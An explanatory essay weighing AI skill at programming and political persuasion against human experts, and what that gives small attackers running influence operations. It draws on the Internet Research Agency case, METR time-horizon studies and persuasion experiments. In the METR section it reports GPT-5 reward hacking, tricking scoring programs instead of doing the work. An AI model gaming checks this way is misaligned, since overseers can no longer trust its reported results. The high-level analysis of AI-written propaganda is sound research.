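# AI skill in coding and persuasion compared with human experts, and what it gives attackers with few resources

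## What a disruptive campaign needs

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can converse, write articles and produce working code. The best of them now match or beat trained people at many programming tasks and at changing strangers' minds in typed conversation. Most uses of these abilities are harmless, but anyone who wanted to disrupt an election or break into a computer network once had to learn the same skills or hire people who had them. Researchers and governments therefore worry about the low-resource attacker, meaning a person or small group with little money, few skilled staff and no state backing. If AI supplies the skill, such an attacker might be able to do what used to require an organisation.

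Election interference is a good case for examining that worry because much is known about how people did it before AI could help. The usual method is an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shift what a public believes or does. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define the term by covertness or deception, so the message itself may be true.

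### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a St Petersburg company whose employees posed online as Americans before and after the 2016 US presidential election. In February 2018 a US grand jury charged the company, two firms that funded it and thirteen Russians. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, contains prosecutors' allegations, not trial findings, but it describes the company's internal workings in unusual detail.

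The agency employed hundreds of people. A management group ran departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. The department that dealt with the United States, sometimes called the "translator project", had more than eighty staff by July 2016. In September 2016 the agency's monthly budget request was more than 73 million rubles, or over $1.25 million. The American campaign accounted for only part of that sum, which covered all of Project Lakhta, including operations aimed at audiences in Russia and other countries. *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement against the project's chief accountant, puts actual spending for all of 2016 at about $12 million.

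The agency's staff started planning more than two years before the vote. They tracked the size and activity of American political groups on social media, and two of them spent three weeks in 2014 travelling through at least nine states to gather intelligence. Staff later wrote to an activist in Texas, who thought they were fellow Americans and advised them to concentrate on "purple states", the ones either party could win. The staff followed the advice and started using the phrase themselves.

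The "specialists" who wrote the posts worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and used lists of US holidays. Reviewers checked whether posts sounded American and sent back corrections. In September 2016, one reviewer criticised the specialist who ran the Facebook group "Secured Borders" for attacking Hillary Clinton too rarely.

The writers needed accounts to post from, so the agency created hundreds on social media, using hundreds of email addresses and, in some cases, the stolen identities of real people. Some accounts had years to gather followers, and a Twitter account that claimed to belong to the Tennessee Republican Party attracted more than 100,000. Technical staff bought space on US servers so that the traffic appeared to come from the United States.

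Distribution took money and a lot of legwork. The agency bought adverts, asked the administrators of large political groups to publicise its rallies, and persuaded real Americans to attend. It paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to stand at a rally dressed as Clinton in a prison uniform. Adverts for a set of Florida rallies in August 2016 reached over 59,000 Facebook users, and about 8,300 of them clicked.

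The people involved hid their work throughout. The funders moved money through about fourteen bank accounts and labelled it as payment for software support. When press reports exposed the work, employees deleted email accounts and other evidence.

According to the accounts that Holt describes, the project budgeted roughly $66,000 for Facebook and Instagram adverts for January to June 2018, less than 1% of a proposed total of more than $10 million. The chief accountant's other headings included salaries, office rent, travel, web content and infrastructure. The main expense therefore seems to have been the organisation itself, which is the sort of cost that AI might plausibly cut. But the figures do not separate out the writers' pay, and the same budget supported Russian-language news outlets, so we cannot tell from them how much a language model would have saved.

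### The claim in four links

The worry that AI could help small attackers predates the current generation of chatbots. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a 2017 workshop at Oxford, that AI could lower the cost of attacks by doing work that ordinarily takes human labour, intelligence and expertise, so that more people could attack, more often and against more targets.

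Brundage and colleagues based their reasoning on two properties of AI systems, efficiency and scalability. A system is efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. Efficiency brings in attackers who could not previously afford the work, and scalability lets existing attackers do more. The paper's example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from someone the victim knows. If AI did the research and writing, the fraudster might not even need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues were more careful about politics, where they thought automated accounts helped to spread false news but said it was unclear how far such accounts shaped public opinion.

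Goldstein and colleagues applied the argument to language models. They expected cheaper text to attract a larger and more varied set of propagandists and to give an edge to firms that run campaigns for hire. They could already point to two trials, each run by one person. A researcher had posted more than 30,000 machine-written messages on the forum 4chan, and a medical student had sent AI-written comments to a public consultation in Idaho, which volunteers later failed to tell apart from comments by people. Both trials are good evidence that one person can produce passable text in bulk, but not that the text changed anyone's mind.

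Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. AI has expert skill at the tasks a campaign involves.
2. That skill replaces labour that was scarce.
3. The campaign therefore becomes cheap enough for small actors.
4. Cheap campaigns cause real disruption.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. AI might beat amateurs but lose to professionals, which would make the claim about skill false. Or AI might have the skill but replace little of what a campaign needs. A model that writes perfect American English does the work of the St Petersburg specialists and perhaps of their reviewers, but it does not by itself supply aged accounts or a person with a flatbed truck.

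Uplift is the useful measure of replacement. It is how much better, faster or more cheaply someone does a task with AI than with their previous tools. Uplift depends on the user as much as on the model. A mediocre model may give far more uplift to someone who had no help than an excellent model gives to an agency with eighty trained staff.

If writing makes up 40% of a campaign's budget and AI makes it free, the campaign still costs 60% of what it did. That is a large saving for a state-backed agency, but the campaign may still be far too expensive for three people with a few thousand dollars. Small actors can run one only if the other inputs also become cheap or the campaign can work without them.

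A cheap campaign may not be disruptive, and this is the easiest point to overlook. Goldstein and colleagues note that campaigns with few resources are less likely to reach their intended audience. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) report that even the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They expect more from swarms, which are many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt with little human direction. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, says the indictment does not allege that the conduct altered the outcome of the election.

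However, a campaign can do damage without persuading anyone. The agency's stated aim was to spread distrust of the candidates and of the political system. Goldstein and colleagues describe operations that only try to distract people from an awkward story, and others that, once discovered, make the public suspicious of honest sources too. For purposes like these, the quality of each message and the persuasive skill of the person or AI that wrote it matter less.

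### Better than which humans?

"AI beats humans" can mean different things depending on which humans the AI is compared with. A random member of the public has no training in persuasion and no particular reason to try hard. A paid crowd worker does short online tasks for money on a platform such as Prolific. Researchers often use crowd workers to represent people in general because they can be recruited in hours, but crowd workers are used to such tasks and are paid to do them. A proven expert has a record of results, ideally at the same task the AI is attempting.

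*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference clearly. In the study, several types of people tried to change strangers' views on British policy questions by typing to them. The scores are average shifts in agreement on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Persuaders | How they qualified | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | Sample representative of the UK | 4.7 |
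| 87 selected amateurs | Top tenth or so of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition | 8.3 |

A system that scored 6 on this test would beat the crowd workers but score below every other group, so a headline calling it more persuasive than humans would be accurate but misleading. Surprisingly, the canvassers did only about as well as amateurs who had advanced through a tournament. This suggests that a job title is a poor substitute for a measured result, or that experience gained elsewhere carries over only partly to typed chat.

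The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. AI has to beat experts to establish that it has expert skill, but to establish that it replaces labour, it has to do the work of the people a campaign would otherwise employ. The agency's specialists were shift workers imitating Americans, not debating champions, so the bar for replacing them may be a good deal lower. Similarly, outscoring a student on a set coding exercise is weak evidence that AI lets a small group do without an experienced programmer.

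### What a persuasion experiment measures

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues follows a common design. Participants first rate how far they agree with a policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them either to talk to a persuader or to join a control group, which goes through the same procedure without the persuasion. In this study, the control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again.

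An attitude point is one point of average shift on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, compared with a control group. The control group is needed because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. They reconsider, or they click a slightly different spot on the scale. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so if the persuaded group ends up at 47 and the control group at 42, the researchers can attribute the 5-point difference to the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues call these percentage points, which can be confusing because that phrase more often means a change in the share of people who hold a view or vote a certain way.

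A shift of 5 attitude points does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. Take ten people, count anyone above 50 as a supporter, and assume for simplicity that the control group does not move at all:

| Starting scores | What the persuasion does | Average shift | New supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at 20, five at 70 | Everyone rises by 5 | 5 points | 0 of 10 |
| Five people at 20, five at 70 | One person goes from 20 to 70, the rest stay put | 5 points | 1 of 10 |
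| All ten at 48 | Everyone rises by 5 | 5 points | 10 of 10 |

The same average fits no converts, one convert or a clean sweep. Everything depends on where people started and how unevenly they moved.

The two measures gave different results in a real experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states charge their residents, while a control group watched an unrelated video. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot's effect was 0.363 points on an index of three questions, each with a scale of one to five. This is equivalent to about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On the fees question alone, the share of people in favour rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the effect on the index was still more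 than half its original size, but the gain in supporters on the fees question had shrunk to about 5 percentage points.

These experiments don't measure votes. Someone can come to support lower fees for immigrants and still vote for a candidate who opposes them, because the party, the economy or the candidate's character matters more to them. The experiments also don't test whether a campaign could have started the conversation. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, where a voter must receive a message before they can accept it. Paid participants receive it by design, but a campaign outside the laboratory has to win exposure, meaning that people in its intended audience actually see the message or have the conversation. If a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points among those who have it, and one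 voter in a hundred has it, support across the electorate rises by 0.05 percentage points, or 500 people in every million.

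## AI and professional programmers

The Internet Research Agency had its own technical staff. A small group without them has to learn to program, hire a programmer, or give the work to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, edit files and test its own code with little supervision. The agent would probably replace a freelancer on a short contract, not a senior engineer at a software company.

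Programming is easier to score than persuasion because a computer can often check the result. The best-known comparison with human programmers comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR expresses an AI's skill as a time horizon, the length of task the AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, so an AI with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at a task that takes an expert two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

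### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR expanded the set to 228 in January 2026. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they range from a few seconds' work to more than a day's. Each task has written instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that scores the answer.

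METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of them graduates of the world's top hundred universities, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

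Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. METR's staff check the runs for reward hacking, where an agent tricks the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of such cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian give the formula:

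ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. α reflects the agent's general ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the base-2 logarithm of t, each doubling of the task's length, whether from one hour to two or from four to eight, lowers the log-odds by β.

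Both horizons follow from this equation. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (α − 1.386)/β. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and the ratio between the two depends only on β.

GPT-5 makes a good worked example. A forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's two original figures for it, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, which makes β roughly 0.56 and, with t in minutes, α roughly 4.0. Those two numbers give a prediction for a task of any length:

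| Time a human expert needs | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. This is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure properly. But it suggests that the tasks GPT-5 can be left alone to do are much shorter than the ones it can often do.

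A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits how much repeated attempts can make up for unreliability. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. In fact, no number of attempts would get it much beyond two thirds of the tasks.

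### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The later figures below come from METR's enlarged set of tasks. Estimates can depend heavily on the tasks used: METR revised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when it changed them.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
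|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Anthropic makes the Claude models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of another Claude model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 17 hours.

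METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, or a little under fourfold a year. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, because the original set gives 165 days from 2023 onward.

The speed of the trend is more certain than any model's exact horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculations while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. The analyst could not rule out that METR's stronger contractors had taken the harder tasks, which might also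 distort the doubling time.

Another difficulty, raised by Nguyen and Fithian, is that equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. The two generally rose together, but tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

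METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, researchers need many tasks around that difficulty. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

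The test already had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not solve, so the model's interval is wide, from 5 hours to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she considered that much too low, partly because agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Cotra estimates that such jobs would take one person weeks or months, though the agents' versions had flaws.

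In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

METR replaced the exhausted test in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used much longer tasks, including some with no automatic score. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles around every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task to be timed, so the week is less exact than the hours METR gave for GPT-5. Even if the true figure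 is half that, the horizon is still more than two working days, up from under four minutes in early 2023.

### Against the best contestants

METR's contractors are competent professionals, not champions. Programming contests provide a harder comparison, because the entrants are proven experts.

In 2025 AI systems placed at or near the top of three major programming contests. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems, OpenAI's system solved all twelve, the best human team eleven and Google's system ten. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent for school pupils, OpenAI's score would have placed it sixth among some 330 human contestants. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals, run by a Japanese contest site, OpenAI's entry came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in a ten-hour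 event.

The AtCoder result is perhaps the most informative. Contestants had to keep improving their approximate solutions to a single optimisation problem with no perfect answer, which is closer to engineering than solving a puzzle with one right solution. One human beat the AI, which finished ahead of the other finalists. The best public models of that year had time horizons of a few hours, so the results are weak evidence of the limits of later models.

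Contest problems are small, precisely worded and new to everyone, and a computer marks the answers immediately. A programmer who has never worked on a large program with colleagues can excel at them. Strong contest results are good evidence of expert skill at designing algorithms and quickly turning them into working code, but people running a campaign rarely have to solve an original algorithmic problem and are more likely to need an ordinary working website.

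### Contractors, employees and maintainers

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce. METR rejects that reading, largely because the people it timed were new to the tasks. A contractor seeing a task for the first time has to work out what the instructions mean and how the files fit together, which an employee who has maintained the same program for years already knows. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new recruit or freelancer could do in two hours, and says someone familiar with the project would probably need less time.

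A second bias works against the AI. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, so a contractor who gave up after six hours is not counted. Such failures suggest that the task was harder than the recorded time implies. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Human contractors fail at these tasks too, so the comparison is less one-sided than it appears.

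The lack of context in METR's comparison is a serious weakness for a company that wants to replace experienced staff, but it matters much less for a low-resource attacker. A small group that needs a website or a program to sort data has no long-serving engineers to replace, and it usually starts the work from scratch. The person it would hire is close to METR's low-context contractor.

The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, the instructions are complete and a program checks the answer. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their scores dropped substantially in later work when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

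The same weakness shows up in SWE-bench, a widely used test in which an AI has to fix real bugs in open-source software. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that when maintainers of such projects reviewed fixes that had passed, they rejected half for poor code quality or breaches of the project's conventions. These flaws matter to maintainers because they want code that strangers can still understand in five years. They matter much less to someone who only needs a site to run for six weeks before an election.

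Records from inside AI companies point to a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own models do at real work. Naam estimates the real-world horizon at an 80% success rate to be roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

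Those ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on another index, rather than using METR's measurements. Employees also choose which tasks to give an AI, and may choose ones that depend on things only they know or that nobody could finish. But the direction of the result is hard to dismiss because, as Faisal reports, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easily checked kind in METR's original set.

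The research group Epoch AI got a similar result on a small scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch's work includes research and writing as well as code, so the result doesn't measure programming alone.

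### Programmers who work with AI

Most programmers use AI as a tool, so another way to measure its value is by how much more they produce with it. This is the simplest kind of uplift, and early results were surprisingly poor.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards believed it had sped them up by about 20%. People's own reports of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence, and this presumably applies to attackers too.

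The result applies to developers who had very little to gain from AI, since they knew their projects intimately and had high standards, and the models of early 2025 had time horizons of around an hour. METR started a second trial later that year with newer tools and more developers. Its estimates leaned towards a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. Since these were likely the tasks where AI helped most, METR considered the estimates of the speed-up unreliable and probably too low.

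METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear numerical target, which suits AI. But the speed-up is measured against an older model, and the gain over working without AI may well be larger.

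These trials all timed programming tasks that someone had already chosen, but making a working product also involves deciding what to build. A company also has to review new code and avoid breaking software its customers rely on. A small group can skip much of that, so it could gain proportionally more from faster coding than a company does.

### Checkable work and judgement

AI struggles more with ill-defined goals than with difficult code. In June, METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions on hard tasks. On a more open-ended research problem, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. By September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

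In its November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for each success. This works well when a computer can recognise success immediately, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when nobody will know for months whether an idea was good. Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 at "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

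AI now writes short, self-contained programs with a clear test of success better than typical professionals do, and usually much faster. These include contest problems and probably most of the scripts, simple websites and data-handling tools that a small organisation would pay a freelancer to build. On checkable projects that would take an expert several days, the best models succeed often enough to rival a contractor, though someone has to catch their failures. Experienced programmers still do better when they know a large system well, when the code has to last, or when the hard part is deciding what to build. Security work includes both kinds of task, since a program can often confirm that a flaw is real but not that an operation against a particular organisation makes sense.

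A group with no programmer can see whether a page loads or a spreadsheet is in the right order, and can ask the agent to try again if not. It is less able to notice a fault that has no visible effect. For a covert operation, the worst such fault is one that reveals who is behind it, and a person who cannot read the code may learn of it only after an investigator does.

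## AI and professional political writers

Researchers have to test political messages on people because no automatic test can show whether a message persuades. Many of their experiments use one-way text, meaning an article, post or message the reader cannot answer. The Internet Research Agency's specialists produced this kind of text every day.

### Real propaganda and amateur writers

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with real propagandists. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as a guide to style, and had it write three new versions.

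In December 2021 the researchers asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the articles' main claims. Each person read articles on two of the topics, and their answers on the other four, given without reading an article, served as the control.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two of the 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
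| GPT-3's articles, written from clearer instructions and examples | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic, from clearer instructions | 52.7% |

GPT-3 did slightly worse than the propagandists when it worked alone, and about as well once a person discarded its two failed articles. The last row makes GPT-3 look better than it would in practice, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing the survey results. A propagandist would have to guess which articles would work, or pay for a survey.

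The effects are large partly because the claims were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US border wall. Most Americans probably had no firm view on this, and the article may have been the only thing they had read about it.

Opinions on familiar policies move much less. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5. The first two compared the AI's messages with ones written by amateurs (crowd workers who already favoured the policy). The first also offered the amateurs a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. The AI's messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 attitude points, and the amateurs' by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the AI's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the amateurs'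 by 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. The third experiment had no human writers, and the AI's messages raised support for policies such as a carbon tax by about 3 points.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether people can pick out the AI's most persuasive messages in advance. Participants each read five AI messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. The chosen messages were about 0.9 points more persuasive than the AI's messages in general, and the confidence interval just included zero. Human selection therefore seems to help much less than the 52.7% in the propaganda experiment suggests.

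Crowd workers set a low standard, and the propagandists were not impressive writers either. Their articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only about half of readers thought them well written. But a real campaign had used these writers, so the fact that GPT-3 nearly matched them is good evidence that it could have replaced some of their labour, even if it is weak evidence of expert skill.

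### Against political consultants

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They recruited eight consultants who worked, or had worked, on message strategy at US political consulting firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three heated issues, and GPT-4 wrote messages of similar length. The experiment included 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

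GPT-4 wrote some of its messages in what the researchers call partisan role-play, adopting the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican without naming the party or using other obvious signs of membership. The Internet Research Agency's staff did something similar by hand when they posed as American liberals and conservatives. The theory is that people listen more readily to someone who seems to share their values.

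The table shows how many attitude points GPT-4 gained over the consultants. A minus sign means that the consultants did better.

| Message | GPT-4 without role-play | GPT-4 posing as a member of the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response to pandemics | 6.3 | 5.9 |
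| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-4 clearly won on the first three messages, although its 3.4-point lead on deportations is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The differences on the last three are small enough to be due to chance.

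The first three messages are all associated with the American right, and all eight consultants were Democrats. The researchers had struggled to recruit conservatives. The consultants' right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so they did not obviously put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe. The best reading is that GPT-4 tied with the experts when they argued for their own side and beat them when they argued for the other. A Republican consultant might well have matched GPT-4 on the right-leaning messages.

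The second half of that result still matters for a covert campaign that posts on both sides of an argument. Such a campaign would otherwise need writers who can argue convincingly for each side, but a model can switch sides at no extra cost.

Role-play itself added little. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party did about 1.2 points better on average than GPT-4's ordinary messages when they argued that elections are rigged or supported deportations or vaccine mandates, and about 1.3 points worse when they argued the opposite. Neither difference was statistically significant. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may have imitated partisans poorly. A real operation could also use slogans and party labels, which the experiment did not allow and which other research has found persuasive.

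The consultants were at a disadvantage because they normally write slogans or speeches, often in teams and over weeks, and here they wrote short essays. Eight people are also a small sample of the profession. Still, the result fits the broader evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, concludes that AI can match human experts at writing static persuasive text.

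Readers were poor at identifying AI-written messages. Those who saw only human-written messages named an AI as the likely author 25% of the time, slightly more often than participants did overall. In Bai and colleagues' experiment on gun control a year earlier, only about 5% suspected an AI, whether a human or an AI had written the message. People seem to have become more suspicious of all text without getting better at telling AI writing from human writing.

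### Why larger models gain little

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that models much larger than GPT-4 would far outperform the consultants it appeared to match in 2023. The researchers had 24 models write three messages on each of ten US policy issues, 720 in all, and tested the messages on 25,982 Americans in April and May 2024. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, but the researchers assumed each had at least 300 billion parameters.

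A model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 attitude points. Larger models did better, but the gain followed the logarithm of size:

extra attitude points = 1.26 × ln(k)

Here k is how many times larger one model is than another, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many additional parameters.

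Even this may overstate the gains from larger models. The study's preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), relied on the logarithmic curve, but the published version found that a curve that levels off sooner fits the data better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion, and one with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 points. These projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. Another curve, which fits slightly worse, would allow a gain of perhaps 5 points.

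The researchers tried to isolate the effect of model size. They used the same 10,000 examples to train the 22 smaller models to follow instructions, and gave every model the same three requests. They chose issues on which opinion could shift in either direction, and adjusted for participants' party, ideology and political knowledge. The pattern held when they compared models within the same family, left out the smallest model, or assumed that the two commercial models were several times larger.

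The flattening probably occurs because the best models have little room left to improve at the basic task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. The best models of 2024 already had perfect scores, while models that averaged two out of three or less persuaded nobody. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer made a significant difference. Message length, reading difficulty, and emotional or moral language did not predict persuasiveness either. Small models were apparently less persuasive because they rambled or argued for the wrong thing. However, the researchers did not assign these scores at random, so something else that improves with size could be responsible.

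With GPT-3, a person had to discard the articles that missed the point. By 2024 this was no longer necessary with the best models, at least for 200-word messages on familiar issues, and those models had little left to gain from following the request better.

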